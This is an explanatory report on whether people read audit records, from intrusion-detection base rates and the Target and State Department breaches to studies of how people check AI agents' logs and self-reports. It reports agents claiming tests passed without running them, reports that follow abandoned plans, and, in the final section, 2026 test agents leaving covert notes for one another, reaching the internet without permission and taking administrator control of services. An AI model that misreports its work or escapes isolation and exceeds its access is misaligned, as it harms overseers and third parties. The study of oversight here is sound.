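Axelsson counted every ten records as one event, which doesn't change the percentages, so he gave the number of false alarms as 1 a day at the lowest rate and 100 a day at the highest. Even if a program wrongly flags only one harmless record in a thousand, about 98% of what it flags is harmless. Catching all intrusions instead of 70% raises the share of real alerts only from 58% to 67% at best, whereas a hundredfold increase in false alarms cuts it to 2%.

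In this office, a program that never raised an alert would still classify 99.998% of the records correctly, so a vendor's claim of high accuracy is almost no evidence that its product detects intrusions.

Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were guesses. Two attempted intrusions a day seems high for a couple of dozen users, and with two a year, only about 0.5% of flagged records would come from real intrusions even at the lowest false-alarm rate. But an intruder who stays for weeks leaves far more than ten records, and the program needs to flag only one of them. If it had a 20% chance of flagging each record of a ten-record intrusion, and the chances were independent, it would flag at least one record in 89% of intrusions. The real figure would probably be lower because records from the same intrusion tend to resemble one another. Still, since one flagged record is enough, there is good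 reason to make rules strict and accept that they will miss most individual records.

In an earlier version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) doubted that even programs looking for known attacks could meet the standard of 1 false alarm in 100,000. By 2000 he had compared published tests, and a few detectors came close, including the best performer in a trial for the US military's research agency DARPA. Others had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, so between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alerts would be real. The DARPA trial used simulated traffic, and the detectors did much worse on attacks their designers had not seen before.

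Axelsson also needed to know how many false alerts a person will tolerate, but found no computer security experiments on this. He relied instead on studies of people monitoring power stations, paper mills and ships, and concluded that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half of its alarms were false.

Researchers have since run some of the missing experiments. According to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), Dutt and colleagues trained one group on simulated alerts of which 52% were real threats, and another on alerts of which 12% were. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were real. The group trained on more real threats caught more of them and raised fewer false alarms. This means they were better at telling threats from harmless activity, whereas Caruso and colleagues found with pictures that rarity made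 people less willing to report a target but no worse at recognising one. Poor alerts may therefore do lasting damage, because analysts who rarely see a real attack don't learn what one looks like.

### Target, 2013

*A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, describes how thieves got into Target's network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They then put software on the tills that copied card details as customers paid, and more software on Target's servers to send the details out.

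| Date in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September | Assessor certifies that Target meets the payment card standard |
| 12 November | Thieves first enter the network |
| 15 to 28 November | Thieves test the card-copying software on a small number of tills |
| About 28 November | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | Thieves install the software for sending data out; first FireEye alerts |
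| 2 and 3 December | Thieves install updated versions and start sending data out; more FireEye alerts |
| 12 December | Justice Department contacts Target |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malicious software |

Target had installed FireEye's malware detection product months earlier for $1.6 million. It raised an urgent alert each time the thieves installed a version of their malware. The Symantec alert was about the same server. FireEye's product had also identified the addresses of the outside servers that were to receive the stolen data, so Target's staff could have blocked those servers.

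According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's security centre in Bangalore picked up the alert and passed it to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target said in March 2014 that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up. Target's staff opened the alert and misjudged it, whereas nobody at the FBI looked at Hanssen's searches until investigators already suspected him.

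Target's staff had also turned off a feature that would have deleted the malicious software automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues say security teams often do this because they don't trust their tools enough to let them delete things the business may need. False alerts therefore made staff slower to believe warnings and made automatic deletion too risky to use, so staff had to deal with threats themselves.

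The alert that Target's team in Minneapolis dismissed had the generic name "malware.binary", which showed little more than that the product had found a suspicious program. The committee's staff suggested that the team might have taken it for a false alarm if the product raised alarms often, but they had no figures on how often it did. They based their report on press coverage and analyses by security companies, not their own investigation, so some of the sequence of events rests on unnamed sources.

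Target had two days to act between the first FireEye alerts and the first data leaving its network, whereas intruders in almost half of Verizon's 2008 cases reached the data within hours. If staff had acted on 30 November, they could have kept most of the card numbers from getting out, although the tills had already been copying them for several days.

### The State Department, 2023

In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which several sources have linked to China, began reading e-mail accounts that Microsoft hosted for governments and companies. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The mail system had a flaw in how it checked keys, so it accepted the forged tokens and treated the intruders as the accounts' owners.

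The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the State Department was the first victim to notice the intrusion. The department's security centre spotted anomalies in access to its mail systems on 15 June. The next day it saw several alerts from "Big Yellow Taxi", a rule its own staff had written to analyse a log of access to individual mailboxes.

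The activity could have passed for normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The department rated the alerts as moderate but contacted Microsoft the same day, a Friday, and investigated over the holiday weekend. By Monday it knew that an intruder had opened six accounts, some belonging to staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

Microsoft initially assumed that the group had stolen passwords or broken into the department's devices, and took ten days to discover the forged tokens. Meanwhile, it worked to identify the 21 other affected organisations. One of them, the Commerce Department, learned from Microsoft on 23 June that it was a victim.

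| | Target | State Department |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the alert | A supplier's general detector of malicious software | A rule the department wrote for its own mail logs |
| Rating | Urgent | Moderate |
| Earlier false alarms | Possible, but not documented | Yes |
| Who handled it | Bangalore, then Minneapolis | The centre whose organisation wrote the rule |
| Response | None before the Justice Department made contact | Contacted Microsoft the same day |

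Target's alert was the one rated urgent, but nobody pursued it. The State Department's alert was sometimes wrong, but it was probably easier to act on because the people who wrote the rule had already decided what kind of behaviour worried them, so analysts had a specific question to investigate about a specific mailbox. A Target analyst who opened "malware.binary" would first have had to work out what the program did.

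It also helped that the same organisation wrote the rule, received the alert and had the authority to call Microsoft. At Target, the team that picked up the alert had to persuade another team to act on it. Staff from the government's cybersecurity agency were already at the State Department looking for intruders, and the anomalies on 15 June made the next day's alerts less surprising.

Neither the board nor the committee says how many alerts either organisation received, so it isn't clear whether the State Department had fewer to deal with. People also remember these two cases because of how they ended. Other organisations have presumably written similar rules and ignored the results, and two cases can't show how often a specific rule and a clear owner lead to a response.

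The State Department's rule depended on a mailbox log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium service, which the department had bought. The board recommended that cloud companies provide basic audit logs at no extra charge. The rule checked what the intruders did rather than whether their logins were valid, so it worked even though they had forged their tokens. Similarly, an AI agent working through a user's account has valid logins whatever it changes, so checking logins wouldn't catch a harmful change.

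The intruders were still detected late. They had been reading some mailboxes for at least a month, and took about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. Microsoft could not be sure when they had started, because logs were kept for only 30 days as standard.

### What analysts mean by a false alarm

Alahmadi and colleagues also surveyed 20 people who worked in security centres. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produced false alarms, 12 that the number of alerts was overwhelming, and 18 that the work needed a person. The researchers recruited mostly through managers they knew, so neither the survey nor the interviews represent the whole industry.

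The 99% in the paper's title comes from one lead analyst, who estimated that 99% of his centre's alerts were false and added that "we still have to look at them." His figure is the share of alerts that were false, while Axelsson's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless records that are flagged. On Axelsson's figures, a false-alarm rate of only 1 in 1,000 would mean that 98% of flagged records were harmless.

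Many of these alerts are what the analysts called benign triggers, in which the rule correctly finds what it looks for but the organisation has an innocent explanation. A common example is an alert about an outdated version of Java that the company knows about and has chosen not to update. Kokulu and colleagues had interviewed 18 people in security centres and found that they didn't consider false positives a serious problem, perhaps because they were thinking only of alerts that the software got wrong.

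Some rules against SQL injection look for the words "drop table", a command that deletes a table from a database. One centre also had a furniture shop as a customer, which sold an item called a drop table, apparently a folding side table, and every sale set off the alarm. The analysts couldn't switch off the rule, because an attacker would use the same words.

An analyst has to know the business to dismiss such an alert correctly. Analysts at one centre saw a flood of network test messages and asked the networking team, who sat beside them but didn't know the source either. The messages came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the analysts. Analysts at centres that work for paying customers often know even less, because customers may be unwilling or legally unable to share their network diagrams.

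An engineer told the researchers that most analysts in these centres were afraid not to raise an alert with the customer, so they raised a lot of them, which the customer then had to read. Some managers also judge analysts by how many alerts they close, which rewards closing them quickly.

Analysts who look carefully at alerts are often right but can't always explain why. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of one centre real alerts from their own systems. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly but seldom gave a correct justification. The 83% depends on the mix of alerts in the test. Where 99% of alerts are harmless, an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time. Without correct justifications, a supervisor who checks closed alerts will find it hard to tell sound judgement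 from a lucky guess, much as hospitals could learn little from the reasons doctors gave for overriding drug alerts.

### How many alerts nobody investigates

Surveys by companies that sell security software often ask analysts to estimate the share of alerts they never look at. The analysts may not know, and the companies benefit from a high estimate. The number of alerts a centre receives is better evidence, because it limits the share its staff could have read.

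For their 2024 study, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained four years of alerts from the security centre of a supercomputing institute at the University of Illinois. The centre had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. If all nine had spent eight hours a day reading alerts, they would have had about 11 seconds for each one at the lower figure and 2 seconds at the higher. These figures exclude alerts from other tools, so the real load was heavier. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, some centres received more than 100,000 alerts a day with fewer than 20 analysts, which by the same calculation leaves under 6 seconds for each.

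People at these centres can't have investigated more than a small fraction of the alerts individually, but they didn't necessarily neglect the rest. From 2020, the Illinois centre had a system that blocked the outside addresses behind some alerts without waiting for a person. A single incident can also produce many alerts. In November 2021, an attacker broke into one of the institute's servers through a badly configured database and used it to attack other computers. The break-in produced 1,101 alerts, of which 1,069 recorded the same kind of login attempt from the same server. An analyst could understand those 1,069 at a glance if the software grouped them.

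Yang and colleagues sorted the 115.6 million alerts by cause.

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 49% |
| Failed attacks | At least 27% |
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |

One alert in 10,000 came from a successful attack. Axelsson thought nobody would care about alerts any more at a rate of 2%, which is 200 times higher. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Axelsson's alerts would have gone straight to a person, while the institute's also fed other software. But he predicted that the problem would get worse, since faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in intrusions. The institute confirmed only 11 successful attacks in just over four years, on a network with more than 17,000 users.

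Even a team that read every network alert could not have detected four of those 11 attacks without another source, such as records from the machines themselves.

Over 20 years, the institute's staff detected 66% of 227 known attacks on the day they happened, though investigating an attack took 53 days on average. The share for all attacks is probably lower, because the 227 include only those that somebody eventually found. The institute is also unusual in letting researchers around the world connect to parts of its network, which produces a lot of odd but harmless activity.

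### Fewer alerts or better sorting

An organisation with too many alerts can sort them after they arrive or write rules that raise fewer of them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on designing network-monitoring rules, cites several studies finding that overly general rules are a bigger problem than missing ones. Sorting software handles the alerts but doesn't fix the rules that raise them.

Sorting alerts can still work well. Roelofs (2024) tested a method that combines the weak signals in many separate alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It identified all 592 attacks with only two false positives, so more than 99% of what it raised was real, far better than any result in Axelsson's table. However, the test could count only attacks that somebody had already identified, so it doesn't show whether the method would miss an attack that nobody has recognised yet. Axelsson noted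 that the detectors in the DARPA trial did worst on new kinds of attack.

Analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues complained that loosely written rules set off too many alerts, but also that narrow ones soon stop working. A rule that checks for a particular internet address, for example, becomes useless when the attacker moves to another. The State Department's rule instead monitored how people used mailboxes, and an intruder can't read e-mail without using a mailbox.

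### Reading flight recorders before the crash

Airlines had a similar problem with flight recorders, which log an aircraft's height, speed, position and control movements many times a minute. Investigators originally read this data only after a crash. Airlines then began to copy it from ordinary flights and screen it with software, a practice called flight data monitoring. International rules have required this since 2005 for airlines' aeroplanes above 27 tonnes, although the United States has left it voluntary.

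The software checks each flight against limits set for each stage. It flags a flight if, for example, the aircraft was too fast shortly before landing, banked too steeply or touched down too hard. An analyst first discards events caused by a faulty sensor. If an event looks serious, a trusted go-between, often a pilot from the pilots' union, may contact the crew in confidence and ask what happened. The airline also looks at the events together, and may find that rushed landings are much more common on one runway than on the others.

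This screening avoids much of the base-rate problem because it looks for departures from normal procedure that sometimes come before a crash. These happen often, while crashes are far too rare to screen for. Suppose an airline makes 100,000 flights a year, and 2% have a landing approach that is too fast. If the software flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 1,900 real events and 980 false ones. About two-thirds of the flags are real, the same share as in Axelsson's best case, even though the false-alarm rate is a thousand times higher.

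Flight data also suit this method better than computer logs do. Every landing follows roughly the same procedure, and engineers can set a speed limit in advance. Nobody can set a similar limit for how many files an employee should open in a day. Agents' changes fall somewhere between the two, because each change can be compared with the person's request. In Okafor's case, a rule could flag any change to a field that the request didn't mention. Such changes would be far more common than fraud.

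Airlines that screen their flights have become safer over the decades, but aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control have also improved, so the accident record can't be used to determine how much the screening contributed. Screening depends on crews' cooperation because the data cover what the aircraft did but seldom why. Pilots are more willing to explain when they don't expect punishment, and the rules generally protect them unless they broke the law or acted deliberately. An employee whose AI agent made a mistake may also prefer not to draw attention to it, particularly if the employee is listed in the log as the person who made the change.

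## 2025 and 2026: how people read what agents record about their work

A coding agent leaves three records of a task: a plan of the steps it tells the user it will take, a log of its tool calls (such as file edits and commands), and a self-report at the end. The agent writes both the plan and the self-report, so a reader can check them only against the log, which the software around the model keeps.

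In M. Okafor's case, the plan might have been to find customer 4471, correct the postal address and confirm the result. The log would show a search, a lookup and two updates. The self-report might be a single line, "I've corrected the postal address", which is true but omits the change to the invoice e-mail.

Most of the research concerns coding agents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for similar data on agents that do other work, but one collection they inspected held only clicks and screen coordinates, without anything the agents had written.

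### What self-reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the three records in 5,851 sessions in which developers used agents on their own code. They defined omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the self-report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

An agent that took 20 actions and mentioned three of them would score 0.85. The average score was 0.906 over the 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a usable report, so the reports mentioned 9.4% of actions on average.

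Much of this is because reports are short, and nobody wants one that lists every file the agent opened. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to one action at most, so "updated all eleven test files" would count as mentioning one edit. Four claims can then cover no more than 7% of 59 actions, however honest and well chosen they are.

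Which actions the report omits matters more than how many, but the omission score gives a file lookup the same weight as a deletion. If Okafor's agent had made 57 lookups and two changes, a report that mentioned only the postal address would score 0.98, and one that mentioned both changes would score 0.97. Okafor would need the second report, but the scores are almost the same.

The researchers also gave a language model each self-report on its own and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored the list against the log with a measure called F1:

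F1 = 2 × (actions in both) / (actions listed + actions in the log)

The average score was 0.202, which the paper describes as recovering about a fifth of the log. The true share may be smaller, because a list with no mistakes scores 0.2 if it contains only about 11% of the log. For example, if the model listed five of a session's 59 actions and made no mistakes, it would recover 8% of the log but score 0.16.

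The omission rate in agents' reports was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A developer therefore couldn't use an incomplete report as a sign that something had gone wrong.

About a third of the claims were about outcomes, such as "all tests pass", rather than actions. A log often can't confirm these directly, and some agents had done nothing that could have established them. In one session the agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another it reported creating a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a project's main code, but the log contained no command to create one.

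### Reports that follow the plan

Agents often departed from their plans, abandoning 27.7% of the planned steps on average. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the self-report then followed what the agent had done or what it had planned to do. They turned each record into a sequence of action types and measured how many of the report's steps appeared, in the same order, in each of the other two:

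repair = (share of the report's steps found in the plan) − (share of the report's steps found in the log)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file twice but never runs the tests, then reports doing all three steps. All three reported steps are in the plan and two are in the log, so the repair score is one-third. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

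Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median score was zero. The score rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation about 0.55). In the sessions with the greatest departures, the reports resembled the abandoned plan more than the log.

Part of this pattern follows from how the score is calculated. If an agent carried out every planned step in order, any step the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the score can't be above zero. The researchers took the mostly negative scores in those sessions to mean that the reports followed the log, but a positive score was impossible there. The evidence that reports drift towards the plan therefore comes mainly from sessions in which the agent did something quite different from its plan.

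Developers were no more likely to correct the code when the agent had departed from the plan. A tool that flagged every departure would therefore raise many false alarms, although developers can only correct mistakes they notice.

The study has other limits. It is a preprint, and about 83% of the sessions used a single product, Claude Code. Plans were recoverable in fewer than half of the sessions, and a language model extracted them from the agents' text. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about one in five of the extracted steps was not in the text. The study measured what reports contain but did not test how well people understand them.

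### An AI judge that believed too much

A company with too many self-reports to check could have a second AI compare them with the logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model this way for claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. They then judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's answers.

| | Model accepted the claim | Model rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|
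| Person accepted the claim | 29 | 7 |
| Person rejected the claim | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 67% of the claims and the person accepted 36%. They agreed on 56%, but at those rates they would have agreed on about 45% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this, was 0.185 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model erred mostly by accepting claims that the person rejected. It accepted 37 of those 63 claims, so a company that relied on it would have missed more than half of the unsupported claims.

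The 36% does not estimate how often agents' claims are true, because the sample excluded claims that the rules had already settled, and the researchers drew it from each category of the model's verdicts, not in the proportions in which claims occur. An unsupported claim may also be correct, since the agent could have done the work in an earlier session. A different model might be a better judge. After seeing these results, the researchers decided to draw no conclusions from the model's verdicts on whether claims were true.

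### How developers check the work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews, held in July and August 2025, with 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. Few of them watched an agent while it worked, and most looked at its reasoning only when something prompted them to. They did most of their checking afterwards and had developed ways to do it without reading everything.

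Several developers treated the plan as a stand-in for the work. They had helped to write it, so if it was sound they assumed that the agent had followed it. This is risky if agents abandon more than a quarter of their planned steps and their reports then tend to match the plan rather than what they did. A developer may find that the plan and the report agree, but the agent wrote both, and the log may differ.

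Others relied on tests. One developer said it was easier to look at test results than to go through the code. That works if the tests are good and the developer sees the actual test output, rather than only the agent's statement that the tests passed.

Spot-checking was common too. One developer looked over the names of the new functions before submitting code and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another asked for a diagram of how data moved through the program, to see whether the main parts were connected properly. These checks can expose a missing file or a function that shouldn't exist, but not a wrong value inside a function.

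When the developers didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." By most definitions this developer reviewed the change record, but they could not have recognised many of the mistakes an experienced Go programmer would see.

At the other extreme, a developer who worked on part of a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Colleagues had to rely on that developer's knowledge of the code to make decisions, so not knowing it would have been embarrassing and harmful. Several other developers read less closely when the program was a prototype they might soon throw away.

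Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the sample was too small to show how common any habit is. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made the results easier to check. Someone who leaves an agent working for a whole day would have much more to read.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four software engineers instead of asking about their habits. The engineers used an agent to write a short program that copied data between Excel files. All four paid close attention at the start, and three read carefully through the planning conversation. When the agent began writing and running code, two of the four looked away from the screen. One engineer's remark on seeing the results gave the paper its title.

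Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the program had, and only two could explain what the first function did. Counting functions is a harsh test, since someone can understand a program without remembering the number. Better evidence is that they mostly stopped once the output looked right, and one said, "It worked." The study had only four people, doing a task the researchers chose, so it can illustrate the problem but not measure it.

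### People who had nothing to do but check

Perhaps developers skim because they are busy, and would find the mistakes if they had time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in three studies with 12 people each. All worked for a large technology company, and eight took part in both the first and second studies. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and leaves a trace of text and screenshots.

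In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once. The researchers had chosen these tasks partly because they sometimes caused errors. The final answer was wrong in 10 of the 12 completed attempts to compare ticket prices at an aquarium. In six cases the agent had guessed the child price because it couldn't find it, and only three people noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website, said "I'm just gonna trust it" and moved on.

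Another participant asked for a pizza and some extra dishes. They read the trace and believed it, but it listed three items added to the basket when the basket held only two.

In the second study, the participants' only job was to decide whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They had summaries in one of three designs, and the full trace was always available on the same screen. In about 108 judgements, they turned to the full trace only 14 times.

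With one design, a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognized only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. They did best, at 65%, with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process look reasonable even when one of the steps went wrong.

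The researchers then combined the checklist with the trace, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the original. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table can be worked out from the percentages and averages the researchers published.

| | Original display | Redesigned display |
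|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers accepted, out of 24 | 22 | 24 |
| Average time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, entirely because people rejected fewer right answers. They caught the same number of wrong answers as before, though about 40 seconds sooner, and they were more confident when they missed one. The rise in confidence was large, at 0.85 standard deviations, but the estimate comes from 11 missed errors with each display, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice that size.

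The green ticks beside the requirements are one likely reason for the extra confidence. The researchers made the checklists by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a tick. A working version of the tool would need software to make the checklists, and the software might add its own mistakes.

These conditions were easier than ordinary work. Participants knew some answers would be wrong, had about five minutes for each, and could search the web. Many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Participants still missed 11 of the 24 errors. If only one answer in 50 had been wrong, they would probably have missed a larger share, as people do when they search X-ray images for rare targets.

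### Pull requests, the change record that people are supposed to read

Software teams already review changes through pull requests, which show each altered line before and after the change. A developer or an agent opens the pull request, a colleague reads it, comments if necessary and approves it, and then the change goes into the main code. The change usually has to wait for this review, as a batch of medicine does before release, so pull requests should be the records of agents' changes that people are most likely to read regularly.

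*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90% of the pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
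| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its level in early 2025. The company also had more active developers, so total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

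If 89% is a fair figure for early 2025, the number of pull requests that a person reviewed more than doubled, while the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading or none at all.

He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that AI-written ones were as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-written ones also got about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval. Human review fell for everyone's code because there was too much to review.

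The company seems not to have suffered for it, at least in the short term, since the share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat. This is weak evidence, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it, and the researchers had no data on defects or on failures that affected customers. It does suggest that reviewers had not been the only thing preventing a lot of obviously broken code. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending, so other companies may not have reached the same volume.

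Several groups have counted reviews in other projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) gives the average share of a project's merged pull requests that had no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports who reviewed pull requests in projects with both agents' and people's work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) is based on a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests.

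| Source | What it counted | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* | Merged with no human review | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* | No human review on record, whether merged or not | About 70% | At least 66% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | Merged with no visible feedback or changes from a reviewer | 79.1% | – |

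The second row combines pull requests that had no review with those that only AI tools had reviewed. The 79.1% is the least useful figure for judging whether people read the changes, because a reviewer who reads a change and finds nothing wrong may leave no trace. The first row, at about a third, is the closest to a count of changes that went in unread, but it may include some that a person looked at without recording it.

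Agents' pull requests went without human review only slightly more often than people's. Many software projects, especially small ones, never had a second person to read changes. Merging a change exactly as proposed is also normal. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that this happened with 54.9% of merged agent-written pull requests and 58.5% of human-written ones.

In the projects that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* covers, the person who looked at an agent's pull request was usually the one who had asked the agent to write it. That person is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but if the agent is only a tool, the person is the author and nobody else has checked the work.

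AI reviewers are not yet an obvious replacement for human reviewers. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 45.2% of the agent-written pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. People may have lost interest in the first group because nobody had commented on them. But in 60.2% of the 98 rejected or abandoned ones that the researchers examined, no more than 30% of the AI comments were useful. A developer who has to read ten comments to find three useful ones has much the same problem as the IRS analysts who worked through EARL's leads.

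The people who build AI systems report similar habits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and far fewer for accounts that run fleets of agents automatically. It quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

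### How agents' records differ from system logs

The IRS's managers, Verizon's clients and the analysts in security centres all failed to read system logs or the reports made from them. Agents' records differ from those logs in ways that could make people more or less likely to read them.

| | System log | Agent's records |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Perhaps a million entries a day in a small office | Typically 59 actions and four claims per session |
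| Language | Codes and field names | Plain sentences in the plan and self-report, commands and file changes in the log |
| Author | The system | The agent writes the plan and self-report, and the software around it keeps the log |
| Reader | Someone who didn't cause the entries | Usually the person who asked for the work |

At ten seconds per action, a person could read a typical session's log in about ten minutes, whereas the analysts at the Illinois supercomputing institute could never have read all their alerts. This advantage disappears as people use agents more. A developer who runs 20 such sessions a day would need more than three hours to read the logs, which could easily be longer than they spent instructing the agents and collecting the results. He and colleagues found that the amount to read can double within a year while the hours available for reading stay the same.

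Plain language also encourages people to at least start reading. A self-report appears in the conversation, whereas someone has to go and find a system log on a server, and most audit trails fail at that stage. But an independent check requires the log, and someone who has read a clear summary may feel that they have already done the reviewing. In the last of the 12-person studies, the redesigned display gave people an excellent summary, which made them faster and more confident but didn't help them catch more errors.

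The record people read most is the agent's own account of its work, which is a reason not to rely on it. The IRS's security reports were poor, but a program produced them from records of what employees had done, rather than from employees' own weekly notes on which taxpayers' accounts they had opened. Agents write such notes by default. Okafor can still open the log just as easily, but the agent's note doesn't indicate which entry to look for.

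Errors are also much more common in agents' work than intrusions are in system logs. Axelsson assumed 20 intrusion records in a million. In the pizza and aquarium study, 16 of the 31 completed attempts at the researchers' tasks gave wrong results, though those tasks were chosen to be difficult. A reader who regularly finds mistakes has a reason to keep looking and learns what mistakes look like. This advantage will shrink if agents get better. Once only one change in several hundred is wrong, the reader will be in nearly the same position as an airport screener and will rarely be rewarded for paying attention.

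The most important difference is that the reader asked for the work, and this has effects in both directions. Security analysts often lack the context to judge an entry, but Okafor knows what the request was and would quickly see that an invoice address had nothing to do with it.

But Okafor asked for the work to get it done, not to supervise it. Like the engineers who wanted an Excel file, Okafor will probably check only what was requested. The postal address is now correct, so to Okafor the agent appears to have done its job. The change to the e-mail address affects the customer, who stops receiving invoices, and the colleague who later has to find out why the customer hasn't paid. Neither of them asked for the work, so neither receives the agent's report.

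## 2026: when the records of agent incidents were read

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Both were measuring how well their models could attack computers, and had left out some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. The organisations the agents broke into hadn't asked for any work, so, like the customer whose invoice address Okafor's agent changed, they got no report. But both companies had the agents' traces, which they call transcripts, and OpenAI also had alerts from ordinary security software.

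The dates in the table come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The OpenAI case has four rows because the company's staff noticed different parts of it at different times.

| What the agents did | When | When the developer learned of it, and how | Record at the time | Who read it first |
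|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: left notes for one another and reached the internet during training | From 12 May (notes) and 26 May (internet) | Late May, from its own staff | Traces and the notes themselves | An internal team; which one is not stated |
| OpenAI: took control of an internal software service | 26 June to 4 July | 27 June, from an alert; full extent on 5 July | Traces, notes and alerts | On-call staff |
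| OpenAI: broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July, by comparing evidence with Hugging Face | Traces at OpenAI, security logs at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July |
| OpenAI: gained control of a research cluster | 13 to 19 July | 19 July, from an alert | Traces and alerts | OpenAI's incident responders |
| Anthropic: entered the systems of three organisations | From April; other dates not stated | 23 and 24 July, from its own review | Traces | Anthropic, working with its test partner |

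In every row a record existed when the events happened, as Verizon had found in most break-ins by human intruders.

### The warnings that OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI's agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. OpenAI intended most of them to work alone, many without internet access. In May, during training, agents began using Artifactory to leave notes for one another. The first, on 12 May, read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Anyone who read the note and knew these agents were supposed to be isolated could have seen that something was wrong. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using this message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

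On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws. They found the agents using Artifactory as a message board and advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity made Artifactory fail, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July.

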